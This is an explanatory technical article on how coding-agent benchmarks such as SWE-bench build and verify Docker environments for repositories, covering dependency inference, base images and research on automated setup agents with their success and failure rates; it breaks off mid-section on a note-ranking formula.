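# Test-verified execution environments for software repositories, and their role in evaluating coding agents

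## What a coding benchmark needs before it can test an agent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code, run commands and see the results. Benchmarks for these agents mostly reuse problems that developers have already solved. The agent gets a real project as it was before the solution and makes its own change. The benchmark then runs the project's automated tests to check whether the change works. Because nobody has to read the code to grade it, the method can scale to thousands of tasks.

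However, the tests can only run where the project runs, and most projects need an operating system, a language runtime (such as a particular release of Python), libraries, perhaps a database, and settings that make all of these work together. Together, these are the project's *environment*. An environment counts as test-verified once somebody has run the project's tests in it and checked the results, rather than assuming it works because everything installed without errors.

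### Repositories, images and tests

A *repository* is a project's files and the recorded history of their changes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) draws 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, including SymPy, a library for algebra, and Django, a framework for building websites. The average task comes with about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting test files.

A *commit* is one saved state in that history, with an identifier that lets anyone restore the files exactly as they were at that point. Developers usually describe a fault in an *issue*, a public report, and propose the repair as a *pull request*, a set of changes that the maintainers review and may merge. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django's username check accepted names ending in a line break, because the `$` sign in a Python search pattern allows one.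 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the merged repair, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines.

A *dependency* is other software that a project needs. SymPy has one required dependency, mpmath, which does arithmetic to any chosen precision. SymPy's package page specifies mpmath version 0.19 or later. The version matters because code that works with one release of a library can break with the next.

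A *container* is an isolated running system on a host computer, and an *image* is the stored file system it starts from. Docker is the usual tool for both. Docker's *What is an image?* gives the example of the PostgreSQL image, which holds the database program, its configuration and everything else it needs. An image can't be changed once it is created; one can only make a new image or add a layer of changes on top. A benchmark can therefore start every attempt at a task from an identical container.

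An image's *build recipe* is the set of commands that produce it, usually in a text file called a Dockerfile and perhaps some shell scripts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, published the recipe for one Django task. It starts from a ready-made *base image*, Ubuntu 22.04. It then installs the package manager conda, creates a Python 3.6 installation, adds many libraries, copies in the Django repository, resets that copy to one commit and installs Django. The recipe has three stages so that tasks can share the slow parts. The benchmark's 850 Django tasks use only 12 middle-stage images.

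The *test suite* is the project's own set of automated checks. Each test runs a piece of the code and compares the outcome with what the developers expect. A *test runner* such as pytest first imports the test files and lists the tests in them. This step is called *test collection*. The runner then runs the tests. The *test command* is the exact line that starts the runner.

### One task, from issue to verdict

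OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a SymPy issue as an example of a good task, with a clear description and a clear test. SymPy's `kernS` function, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed when a user gave it `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it tried to read the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. The user's issue contains little more than the few lines that trigger the crash and the resulting error message.

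The agent receives the issue text and the repository at the commit just before the developers' repair. It does not see the tests that will grade it. Jimenez and colleagues obtained those by splitting the developers' pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and everything else became the *reference fix*, also known as the gold patch. For `kernS` the test patch contributes this line to a test named `test_kernS`:

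`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

When the agent has finished, a program called the evaluation harness does the following.

1. It resets the repository to the earlier commit and installs it in the prepared environment.
2. It applies the test patch, then the agent's change.
3. It runs the test command on the test files that the developers' pull request touched.
4. It passes the output through a *log parser*, code that extracts a result for each named test.
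5. It compares those results with two stored lists.

Jimenez and colleagues made the lists when they built the benchmark, by running the same tests once without the reference fix and once with it. A *fail-to-pass* test failed without the fix and passed with it. `test_kernS` must be one, because its new line triggers the crash. A *pass-to-pass* test passed both times. In this task, the pass-to-pass tests are other tests in the same file, and they detect when an agent fixes `kernS` but breaks something nearby. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

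To pass, an agent's change must make every test on both lists appear in the output as passed, with no partial credit. A test missing from the output counts as failed. If the change can't be applied to the files, even after the harness tries to clean up its formatting, the score is zero. The change doesn't have to resemble the reference fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench's best-known subset in February 2026, mainly because of flawed tests and leaked solutions. Most later collections still use the format described above, including ones that have replaced SWE-bench for testing frontier models.

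### How a missing library fails a correct answer

Suppose an agent repairs `kernS` correctly, but the harness grades it in an environment without mpmath. According to SymPy's documentation, SymPy then fails to import. The test file imports SymPy, so the runner stops with an error during test collection and never runs `test_kernS`. The log parser finds no result for that test. A missing test counts as failed, so the agent scores zero.

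An agent that had done nothing would also score zero. The pass-to-pass tests are also missing from the output, so the correct repair looks like a change that broke the whole library. The grade depends on both the agent's change and the environment, which makes the environment part of the measuring instrument. If the agent also works in that environment, the fault hinders it before grading, because it cannot run SymPy to reproduce the crash or try out a repair.

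A missing mpmath would be hard to overlook. Most ways of installing SymPy also install mpmath automatically, and without it the reference fix would fail too, so the benchmark's makers would have discarded the task. The faults that get through are smaller or appear later. A library may be one release too new and make two tests out of fifty fail, and under the passing rule one failed test is enough to fail the agent. Or the environment may have worked when the makers checked it, but somebody else has since rebuilt it on a different machine. OpenAI found setups in the original SWE-bench in which tests failed whatever the agent did; its examples from 2026 are a different operating system and a different Python version.

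### Built, built again, and right

People can mean different things when they say an environment "works." The weakest claim is that its build recipe finishes without an error. Epoch AI built 2,290 of the 2,294 SWE-bench images for ordinary PC processors. It also offers 1,819 images for arm64 processors, which it says it has not tested, so all we know about them is that they could be built.

An environment that was built once may not build the same way again, because its recipe downloads most of what it needs from the internet while it runs. The Django recipe requires `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, so it installs whichever suitable release of that library is available that day, and the same recipe can produce a different image a year later. If a package has moved or disappeared, the build stops. Epoch AI expects this to get worse with time, since some SWE-bench issues date from 2015 and need correspondingly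 old software. One of its engineers lost a day to a small problem of this kind. He had set an option that tells Python's installer, pip, not to keep downloaded files. Current manuals give its value as 1, but that value crashes versions of pip before 19, and the oldest tasks use pip 10.

One defence is to write exact version numbers into the recipe, which the SWE-bench recipes generally do not do. The other is to keep the finished image instead of rebuilding it, which takes up disk space. Epoch AI kept the images and cut the full set from 684 to 67 gibibytes by arranging the layers better.

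Finally, a benchmark's tests must give correct results, which neither a successful build nor a faithful copy guarantees. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how it runs the subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened in 2024. All 500 images built, but Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. For instance, some tests need network access, and some repository versions clash with the libraries listed for them. At least one run by the benchmark's own developers had solved 11 of those 16, so most of them were feasible, but the environment was unsuitable.

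The natural way to check a benchmark's verdicts is to grade the reference fix as though an agent had submitted it. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that, after the developers rebuilt the environments, the reference fix passed consistently in 2,289 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. This is strong evidence that one correct answer can pass, but it provides no evidence that wrong answers fail or that correct answers written differently pass, which depends more on the tests than on the environment.

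An environment can have either of these properties without the other. A stored image can give correct verdicts for years after its recipe has stopped working, and a recipe that specifies every version exactly can reproduce the same broken environment each time. The stored image is enough for someone who only wants to run a benchmark, but anyone who has to change the image or move it to another kind of processor also needs the recipe.

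### From twelve repositories by hand to thousands by machine

Jimenez and colleagues made the first SWE-bench environments by hand, one for each release version of a repository. A separate environment for each task would have given the best chance of a clean installation but required a lot of manual work. A single environment per repository, based on its latest version, typically did not suit older versions of the code. For each release version, they took the most recent task, read the project's README and contributor guide, and worked out the Python version, libraries and installation command. They also wrote log parsers for the individual repositories.

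Of 93,139 pull requests, 11,407 had the right form (merged, tied to an issue, with changes to tests), and only 2,294 of those became tasks. Problems with the environments don't explain all of that loss, because a candidate also drops out if none of its tests goes from failing to passing. But the step in which Jimenez and colleagues installed each candidate and ran its tests generally removed about half by itself. For Requests, a library for web requests, 44 of 84 candidates survived, compared with 11 of 107 for the web framework Flask.

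The hand-built environments also didn't work reliably on other people's computers. They originally relied on conda, which keeps a chosen version of Python and its libraries in a separate folder but doesn't control the operating system. The SWE-bench developers later called this "underspecified". In April 2024 they specified exact package versions, but results still varied with the platform and the user's configuration. In June 2024 they switched to Docker, with an image for each task built on about 60 shared environment images.

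A few patient people can build sixty environments, but little of the work carries over from one project to the next. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three jobs that had remained manual: building the environment, writing the parser for each project's test output, and confirming that the tests go from failing to passing. Some dataset makers did without execution environments. On the hosting site Hugging Face, zengliangcs asked in *Missing FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS Fields* why one large training set lacked the two test lists. The answer was that the lists require an execution environment, which was "too costly for us".

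Much of the demand for such tasks comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times and learns from the test results, which takes far more tasks than an evaluation does. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) assembled 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages, about three hundred times as many repositories as SWE-bench had. To install the repositories, it used a *setup agent*, a language model that runs commands and reads their output.

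Badertdinov and colleagues' agent works out one setup per repository, from the latest task, and the pipeline reuses it for all the others. Jimenez and colleagues had rejected this approach as too coarse. Someone who has spent an afternoon on an environment wants as many tasks from it as possible, but Badertdinov and colleagues could accept more failures because they began with some 580,000 candidates and used tests to discard any that did not run. Guo and colleagues give an idea of the price. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, their agents produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues, at an average of 4.5 cents each.

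## Choosing the base image and finding the dependencies

Builders assemble an environment in layers, starting with the operating system, as in the Django recipe above. For a repository that nobody has set up before, most of the work is finding out what belongs in each layer, because developers rarely list everything their project needs in one place. Some requirements are in files that programs read, and others are in instructions for people. The rest may not be written down at all, because they were already on the developers' computers.

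### Where to look for each layer

The *runtime* is the program that executes code in a given language, and a repository may need a particular version of it. Python developers often state which versions they support in a file named `pyproject.toml` or `setup.py`. A builder who ignores this and installs the operating system's default version can get one that is years out of date. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up Nuxt, a web framework that needs version 20 of Node.js, the usual runtime for JavaScript outside a browser. The agent installed Node.js with apt, the package manager of its Ubuntu 22.04 container, and got version 12.

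*System libraries and compilers* are harder to find. A Python package may contain C code that must be compiled during installation, or it may call a system library. The installer pip supplies neither the compiler nor the library. Horton and Parnin (2019), in *DockerizeMe*, give the example of a short script that captures network traffic with a package named pcapy. Installing pcapy fails with a compiler error because it needs the header files of a system library called pcap. No apt package has that name. The header files are in libpcap-dev, while libpcap0.8 lacks them, and nothing in the script points to libpcap-dev. The best place to find such a name is often a Dockerfile or a *continuous integration* (CI) file in which a developer has already solved the problem. CI is a service that installs a project on a fresh machine and runs its tests whenever somebody proposes a change, and its configuration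 files are usually in the repository.

A repository contains more evidence of which *language packages* it needs. Developers list them in a *manifest*, such as Python's `requirements.txt` or JavaScript's `package.json`, usually with a range of acceptable versions. Many projects also have a *lock file*, in which a package manager records the exact version it chose for every package, including the packages that other packages need. A lock file is the better guide when one exists, although Chen and colleagues describe an awkward case in which a JavaScript project has lock files from two package managers, npm and pnpm. Finally, the source code contains *imports*, lines that load a module by name.

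Some projects also need a *service*, meaning another program that must be running, and *configuration*, such as an environment variable with that program's address. RQ, a job queue for Python, needs a running Redis database and a variable named `REDIS_HOST`. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes Graph2Env, a system that stores a repository's requirements in a graph. Graph2Env found both of RQ's requirements in the project's metadata, build and workflow files, and test code.

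CI files seem to be the most useful of these sources. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, tried their tool SetUpAgent on 154 repositories, mostly Python applications. It set up 44 with every source available, 33 with only CI files, and 15 with only text files, such as READMEs. This is probably because leaving a new dependency out of a CI file soon makes the project's own tests fail, whereas a README can stay wrong for years.

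### Needs that appear only when something runs

Even careful reading misses some requirements, and one fault often hides the next. Pan and colleagues describe a typical sequence. Installing a package reveals that a compiler is missing. After the compiler is installed, the build stops at a missing system library. Adding the library lets the test runner import the test files and list the tests, but the need for a database only becomes apparent when the tests run.

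Pan and colleagues also measured the last step of this sequence by running the tests in the environments where Graph2Env had succeeded, meaning that pytest could list the tests. Of the tests that failed, 55.6% ended in a type of error that mainly occurs when a service such as PostgreSQL is not running, and another 21.9% ended in a type that mainly indicates missing configuration. Test collection can't reveal these faults because it imports the test files without starting any services.

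A wrong choice can also go unnoticed for a while. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) describes an attempt to set up DataHub, which combines Java services, Python tools and a JavaScript frontend. The agent's seventh command installed Node.js 17 without an error, but that release comes with a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that lacks an old hashing method the frontend needs in order to build. The failure appeared only at the fourteenth command, when the agent checked the frontend. By then it had installed several other things on top of the wrong runtime.

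### Base images for each language and version

A builder can avoid some of these mistakes by starting from an image that already contains a suitable runtime. Badertdinov and colleagues prepared such images in advance for each of their languages. A language model wrote each recipe from a shared template, with instructions to build on official images where possible, add only tools that many projects need, and assume nothing about any particular repository. The base image for Julia, a language for scientific computing, adds git, download tools, C and Fortran compilers, the build tool cmake and the OpenSSL development files to the official Julia 1.10 image.

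A language needs several images when its projects depend on different major versions. For Java, Badertdinov and colleagues made separate images with versions 11, 17 and 21 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), which contains the compiler and the runtime. All three are long-term support releases, so many projects use one of them. A project that uses features introduced in Java 21 can't compile with JDK 11. An old project may fail with JDK 21 because its build tool is too old to run on it, or because Java's developers have since removed something the project uses.

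The choice between these images matters all the more because the setup agent's instructions forbid it to record any command that installs a language or runtime. Its saved recipe is supposed to contain only what is specific to the repository. If it starts from the wrong JDK, the recipe can't correct that. Badertdinov and colleagues put an incompatible toolchain version first in their list of common setup failures, although they give no counts. (A *toolchain* is the set of programs that turn source code into something that runs, such as a compiler and a build tool.)

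Other builders start with a barer image. Chen and colleagues give their agent Ubuntu 22.04 with git and a copy of the repository. Vergopoulos and colleagues use the same Ubuntu release with common build tools but no Python packages. A barer image leaves the agent more to set up correctly. A fuller image takes up more disk space and can hide a requirement. If the image happens to include a compiler, nobody notices that the project needs one until somebody moves the recipe to a smaller image.

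The images can take up considerable disk space. Graph2Env installs compilers for 139 of 200 repositories, so that packages without a ready-made binary will still install, and it seldom deletes the files it has downloaded. Its images average 3.3 gigabytes, while those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, average about one gigabyte on the same repositories.

### An import named docx

Once the runtime is in place, a builder can install the language packages, but a package's name may differ from the name that code imports. For example, a Python program that works with Word documents may contain the line `import docx`. The module it needs usually comes from the package python-docx. Running `pip install docx` installs the wrong package, because PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also has one named docx.

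A Python package and the modules inside it need not share a name. The module `PIL` comes from the package Pillow, `bs4` comes from beautifulsoup4, and biopython provides two modules, `Bio` and `BioSQL`. Horton and Parnin cite earlier work in which a package with the same name as the import existed only about 45% of the time. Even a package with a matching name may be impossible to install. When they wrote, PyPI had an entry called PIL, but it contained no installable version.

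Pan and colleagues found the docx mistake in a real setup. The developers of an open-source project called Wegent import `docx`, and the correct package, python-docx, was there to find in the project's manifest. Repo2Run, a setup agent for Python, lost track of the manifest as its run went on and installed docx instead. Graph2Env had stored the link between the import and the package in its graph, and from this it produced the right command:

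`python3 -m pip install 'python-docx>=1.1.0'`

When the manifest leaves a package out, the builder has to infer it from the import. Python can report which modules an installed package provides, but that doesn't help before the package is installed. A program that infers packages from imports therefore needs a table, prepared in advance, that matches import names to package names.

### Lists made before anything runs

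*Static inference* means working out a project's dependencies by reading its code without running it. A simple tool, pipreqs, collects the imports in a project's source files, uses a table to convert them to package names, and writes a `requirements.txt`. Its developers added the table in May 2015, according to the pipreqs package page. They describe pipreqs as a convenience for people who want a requirements file for a new project, which is an easier task than reconstructing the environment for someone else's project.

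To build DockerizeMe, Horton and Parnin took 10,000 leading Python packages, tried to install each one and recorded the modules it provided. They also looked for undeclared dependencies in the error messages. Installing PyHum without numpy, for instance, fails with a message to install numpy first. For system libraries, they analysed public projects' Dockerfiles to see which packages developers install together. Projects that install pylibmc with pip usually also install libmemcached-dev with apt, which pylibmc needs to compile. Given a new script, DockerizeMe looks up the imports, follows the recorded dependencies and writes a Dockerfile that installs everything in a workable order.

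DockerizeMe was tested on 2,891 single-file Python scripts from GitHub. These were difficult cases, because installing a package with the same name as each import had already failed to fix them. DockerizeMe removed the import errors from 892 scripts (31%), but only 473 of those then ran without any error. Many of the others had faults of their own, but 91 stopped because Django lacked a required setting, which can't be supplied by installing packages.

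Horton and Parnin examined 30 of the scripts that still had import errors. In 15, DockerizeMe could not identify which package supplied an import. In four it had missed an indirect dependency, and in three it had found the right package but the script needed a different version. DockerizeMe had recorded only the latest version of each package, so it could not have found the right version. In the other eight, no package from PyPI or apt would have helped. One script, for example, was a plugin that runs only inside a text editor.

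A larger table would have fixed many of these cases, but a more basic weakness is that the tool computes the list only once. If the table links `docx` to the wrong package, pip installs that package without an error, and the program then fails when it runs. The failure is a strong hint that the list is wrong, but the tool has already finished and can't correct it.

Pan and colleagues tested pipreqs on 200 Python repositories. They installed the packages it listed for each one in a standard Python 3.10 image, then checked whether pytest could list the project's tests. Of the 200 images, 111 built, but only 20 passed the check. In the other 91, every listed package installed but the tests still would not load. Graph2Env, which revises its graph after each failure, passed the check on 162 repositories. The comparison puts pipreqs at a disadvantage because Pan and colleagues favoured repositories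 that an agent could not set up within ten steps, had pipreqs list packages without version numbers, and used a fixed recipe that could not add system libraries or change the Python version.

The weakness remains when a language model writes the list. Badertdinov and colleagues compared their setup agent with a fixed procedure in which the same model read a shortlist of files, wrote the installation and test commands, and revised them using the error logs. They tested both on 103 repositories in ten languages and counted a setup as correct only if it gave exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as a verified manual one. The fixed procedure succeeded on 12.1% of the repositories with one attempt and on 15.7% with ten. The agent, which could decide after each command what to look at next, succeeded on 56% to 63% with ten attempts, depending on its settings. Repeating the fixed procedure helped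 little, probably because it read the same files each time and missed the same things.

### Package versions from the right date

Benchmark tasks come from old commits, so an installer can also pick library versions that are too new for the code. If the manifest of a commit from April 2022 lists a library without an upper version limit, the installer will install today's release, which may lack functions that the old code calls. Tests then fail for reasons unrelated to the issue. A newer library might also hide the original bug, so that the test meant to detect it passes before anyone has fixed the code.

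Vergopoulos and colleagues designed SetUpAgent to deal with this for Python repositories. It works as follows.

1. It looks for the Python version in `setup.py` or `pyproject.toml`. If neither file gives one, a language model collects hints from other sources, and SetUpAgent chooses a version that fits them, taking into account when the issue appeared.
2. It gathers READMEs, contributor guides, CI files and the web pages they link to, and discards those with nothing about installation or testing. The model then extracts the installation and test commands from the rest.
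3. It routes every installation of Python packages through uv, a package manager that can ignore all releases after a given date. It sets that date to the day when somebody opened the issue.
4. It runs the commands in a clean container. If something fails, the model reads the relevant part of the error message and changes the commands, for up to four rounds.
5. It accepts the setup if the model judges from the output that installation and testing worked and at least 95% of the tests pass.

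For an issue from 11 April 2022, the installation command might look like this:

`uv pip install -r req.txt --exclude-newer 2022-04-11`

The manifest can keep its loose version requirements. A line such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, which made the Django recipe unpredictable, now resolves to the newest release that existed on that day. The same date limit applies to indirect dependencies, which developers often don't list. Running the command again a year later should give the same versions, unless somebody has withdrawn a release since.

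SetUpAgent also saves commands that have worked. Within each repository, it starts with the most recent task and works backwards, using the saved commands as a starting point for older versions. This is a compromise between an environment for each release, as in Jimenez and colleagues' work, and a single setup per repository, as in Badertdinov and colleagues'.

The date limit covers only Python packages, so apt still installs whatever the Ubuntu archive offers today. Also, if the developers' fix depends on a library released in the short time between the issue and the fix, uv will not install that library. The reference fix will then probably fail, and the task will be excluded.

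SetUpAgent takes only about 30 seconds per repository, but it fails on most repositories it has not seen before. It set up 28.6% of the 154 repositories mentioned above and 21.6% of 2,377 others, which Vergopoulos and colleagues drew from the most downloaded packages on PyPI. Once it had succeeded with a repository, it also succeeded on 58.5% of the tasks they collected from it in the first group and 71.5% in the second. Without the rounds of repair, the number of working repositories in the first group fell from 44 to 11. Vergopoulos and colleagues also inspected five failures by hand and found build errors in all of them. In four, finding the installation instructions required following at least two links on web pages. In three, the only documented way to test the application was to start further Docker containers, which SetUpAgent can't do.

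### What goes wrong most often

Two studies from 2026 counted the causes of failed setups and reached very different results.

| | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failures classified | 904 | 25 |
| Source of the failures | Three attempts per repository, two models on each of four collections | The best of three trials |
| Languages | Mostly Python | Nine, with 12 of 112 tasks in Python |
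| Starting image | Ubuntu 24.04 with build tools | Ubuntu 22.04 with git |
| Usual test of success | pytest can list the tests | The tests run to the end |
| Largest cause | Incomplete dependencies, 45.6% | Toolchain and runtime, 60% |

Li and colleagues began with 1,019 records of failures by their setup agent, HerAgent, and removed those with outside causes, such as network faults or missing passwords, which left 904. A language model summarised each record and suggested a cause. Two researchers then examined the logs and independently chose one main cause for each record. They agreed on 70% of the records, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1), and settled the rest by discussion.

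Their largest category, incomplete dependencies, includes any package, build component or local file that the project needs and the environment lacks. For example, the data analysis library pandas failed to build because the module `mesonpy` was missing. Conflicts account for 17.5%. In one banking project, the requirements for Flask contradicted each other, so pip could not resolve them. Errors in scripts the agent wrote and unsuitable test commands each account for 12.5%. Missing system tools and libraries make up 6.3%, the wrong runtime or toolchain 4.6%, and incomplete preparation for the tests 1%.

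Chen and colleagues' agent, EnvPilot, looks up relevant advice in a collection of 667 short notes from earlier setups, each with a problem, an explanation and a command. In its best trial, it set up 87 of 112 tasks. Chen and colleagues read the logs of the other 25 and sorted the failures into categories, none of which was for missing packages. They attributed 15 failures to the toolchain or runtime, four to restrictions in the container or operating system, and four to trouble with compiled code and system libraries. In the last two, the agent had misread the project. It took the PHP interpreter, which is written in C, for a Go project.

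Of the 25 failures, 15 involved the runtime or toolchain. At Li and colleagues' rate of 4.6%, only about one would have, so the difference is too large to be due to chance in a small sample.

Much of it probably comes from the choice of repositories. Li and colleagues' success counts imply that about 68% of HerAgent's failed attempts were on a single collection of 420 Python repositories. (The records outnumber the failed attempts, so they may divide slightly differently.) A setup passes there once pytest can list the tests. This requires importing every test file, so one missing package is enough to cause a failure, whereas a stopped database usually does no harm. By contrast, Python was not the main language in 100 of the 112 tasks given to Chen and colleagues' agent, which often had to find and install the right version of Node.js, Java or Rust on an almost empty system. Code in the compiled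 languages also had to compile before any test could run.

The two studies also recorded failures at different stages. More than half of HerAgent's failed attempts were on repositories that it set up successfully in another attempt with the same model, so many were avoidable mistakes, and a package is easy to forget. EnvPilot's failures come from its best trial, and it had notes on common problems such as a missing library. It makes sense that the remaining problems were harder, but testing this explanation would require the causes of failure without the notes, which Chen and colleagues did not publish.

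Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Chen and colleagues' toolchain category includes cases in which the agent installed the right tool but could not start it. With Nuxt, the agent installed pnpm but failed to update the list of folders the shell searches for programs. Li and colleagues' category covers only runtimes and build tools of the wrong version, and they count binary incompatibilities between packages as dependency conflicts. The cases are similar where the definitions overlap. Li and colleagues' example is Deno, a JavaScript runtime, and one of Chen and colleagues' examples is uv. Both are written in Rust, and both setups failed because the agent used version 1.75 of the Rust tools when the project needed a newer edition of the language. A base image with a recent Rust release would have prevented both failures.

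## Agents that build the environment by trial and repair

Many requirements appear only when something runs, so most recent systems use a setup agent that can try a command, read the error and try something else. The agents mostly use the same basic loop, but they differ in how they recover from mistakes and how they turn a working container into a recipe that works for other people.

### The build loop

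Hu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Repo2Run*, define the task compactly. At any moment a container is in some state *S*, which includes all its files, packages and settings. Running a sequence of commands *C* changes that state to δ(*S*, *C*). For a given repository, the agent must find a base image *B* and a sequence of commands *P* such that the state

*S* = δ(*B*, *P*)

passes a check, such as running the project's tests. The agent therefore needs a good *P* as well as a good *S*. It may reach a working state after forty commands, many of which failed or did nothing useful, and it still has to produce a list that leads from *B* to the same place.

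The usual loop is as follows.

1. Start a container from a base image and copy in the repository at the chosen commit.
2. Inspect the manifests, CI files and installation instructions.
3. Run a command, or a short script, that installs something.
4. Run the check, which is usually test collection or the tests themselves.
5. If anything fails, read the error, choose a repair and go back to step 3, or to step 1 if the base image is wrong.
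6. Once the check passes, save the necessary commands as a build recipe.
7. Do a *clean rebuild*, which means running the recipe in a fresh container and repeating the check there. If this fails, go back to step 5 with the new error.

The agent stops when step 7 succeeds or when it runs out of time or steps. Pan and colleagues allowed 100 calls to the language model and two hours per repository. Some systems skip step 7, and many of their recipes do not work.

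Badertdinov and colleagues compared their agent with a fixed sequence of prompts, and their results also show how much repeated attempts help. The table gives *pass@k*, the share of the 103 repositories for which at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeded.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, large model | 12.1% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 15.7% |
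| Agent, small model | 17.4% | 30.5% | 36.9% | 46.1% |
| Agent, large model, longest context | 27.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 62.7% |

Even the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder did better in a loop than the 480-billion-parameter version did without one. The size of the context window mattered much less, and with so few repositories the differences could easily be chance.

Repeated attempts help less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. If every repository had the same 27.1% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed on about 96% of repositories (1 − (1 − 0.271)¹⁰). The actual figure was 62.7%, so some repositories must be easy for the agent and others nearly impossible. For the fixed sequence, the same calculation gives 72%, but the actual figure was 15.7%.

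Making ten attempts is also useful only if there is a way to identify the one that worked. Badertdinov and colleagues had manual setups to compare against, which a new repository would lack. For their full dataset, they made one attempt per repository and succeeded on about 20% of them. The agent averaged 25 turns per repository and cost about nine cents each, or roughly $1,900 for all 21,692. Building and testing the individual tasks was a much larger job, requiring 583,809 image builds and about 26,400 hours of machine time.

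*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a repository and writes a script to test a particular fix. The system runs the script on the code with and without the developers' fix. Unless the script fails without the fix and passes with it, the agent gets the result and tries again. Retrying with this feedback raised the success rate on a held-out set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

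### Undoing a failed command

A command can fail and still change the container. Suppose an installation script replaces one library with an older version and then stops because it can't find another. The agent carries on and eventually gets the tests to run, perhaps only because of the older library. If the Dockerfile leaves out the failed command, a rebuilt container gets the newer version. If it includes the command, Docker stops building at that line.

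Repo2Run, Hu and colleagues' agent for Python repositories, saves the container with `docker commit` before running a command and restores it if the command returns a nonzero *exit code*, the usual signal for failure. Commands such as `cat`, which only displays a file, don't need this precaution. If Repo2Run changes the base image, it discards all the earlier commands and starts again.

A conventional program then converts the remaining successful commands into a Dockerfile by fixed rules. Many of the rules deal with differences between a Dockerfile and a live terminal. For example, an agent in a terminal can set a variable with `export` and use it in later commands, but in a Dockerfile the variable would disappear because each `RUN` line starts a new shell. The program therefore writes an `ENV` line, which makes the setting permanent. It also records the version of every package the agent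 installed.

Repo2Run, using GPT-4o, set up 361 of 420 repositories (86.0%), and all 420 of its Dockerfiles built successfully. Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version of Repo2Run | Dockerfiles that built | Working environments |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 420 | 361 |
| No restoring after failed commands | 407 | 351 |
| Only a command line, without the special actions | 388 | 175 |
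| Language model writes the Dockerfile | 82 | 58 |

Restoring the container made only a small difference. Most of the gain came from the special actions, such as managing a list of packages to install, and from the fixed rules for writing the Dockerfile. GPT-4o was bad at turning a long history of commands into a Dockerfile, even when those commands had produced a working container. Newer models are much better at this. In 2026, Pan and colleagues had Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write Dockerfiles for 200 repositories, and 171 of the Dockerfiles built.

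### Going back to an earlier mistake

Restoring the container after a failed command doesn't undo the damage from an earlier command that succeeded. In the DataHub setup, for example, undoing the last command would have left the wrong version of Node.js in place.

*SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Python repositories that lets the agent go back further. Before trying a fix from its collection of earlier solutions, the agent saves a snapshot of the container on a stack. If the fix fails immediately, SetupX restores that snapshot. If the fix seems to work but causes trouble later, the agent can go back several snapshots, but it has to judge for itself where the trouble began.

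HerAgent makes that judgement easier by dividing the setup into blocks, such as system packages, the language runtime, project dependencies and test tools. Each block has its own check, and HerAgent saves a snapshot of the container whenever a block passes. If a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it in the live container. It then adds the repair to the block's script and reruns the whole block from the previous snapshot. If the cause seems to be in an earlier block, the agent returns to the snapshot taken before that block and reruns everything from there.

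Li and colleagues describe an agent setting up Apache Cassandra, a database. The setup failed in the fifth block, when a command for inspecting the database would not run. The agent traced the problem to the third block, where it had installed a Python driver from source. It went back to the end of the second block, installed version 3.29.0 of the packaged driver instead, added some missing components and reran the later blocks. Such long steps back were rare. Li and colleagues recorded 20 across four collections of repositories, and 14 of those setups succeeded.

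Each modified version of HerAgent was also tested on 54 repositories in seven languages, using GPT-5.4. A repository counted as a success if any of three attempts worked.

| Version of HerAgent | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90.7% |
| One command at a time, with repairs saved | 77.8% |
| Failed blocks rewritten from scratch | 74.1% |
| One command at a time, with failed commands undone | 53.7% |
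| Eight arbitrary chunks instead of meaningful blocks | 48.1% |
| Whole script rewritten after a failure | 46.3% |
| Repairs made in the container but not saved in the script | 25.9% |

With only 54 repositories, the order of the middle rows isn't certain, but the last row is far below the first. Without saved repairs, two thirds of the setups got through every block in the live container, but only 37% did so again when HerAgent ran the scripts from the beginning. An agent can fix a container much more easily than it can keep a complete record of the fix, a weakness Hu and colleagues also found in recipes written by GPT-4o.

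### Keeping solutions for other repositories

The same problems recur across projects, but most agents start each repository with no record of earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues describe Repo2Run's attempt to set up fhempy, a Python extension for home automation. The project uses Poetry, a package manager with its own lock file. When Poetry reported a conflict, the agent repeated similar commands several times, then switched to pip, which chose different versions and caused further errors.

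SetupX has a collection of notes for such situations. One of them describes this kind of Poetry conflict, advises against switching to pip and gives the commands to try instead. Each note also has a record of how often SetupX has retrieved it and how often it helped. When the agent gets stuck, SetupX searches for notes that resemble the current problem and ranks them by this score:

score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × boost

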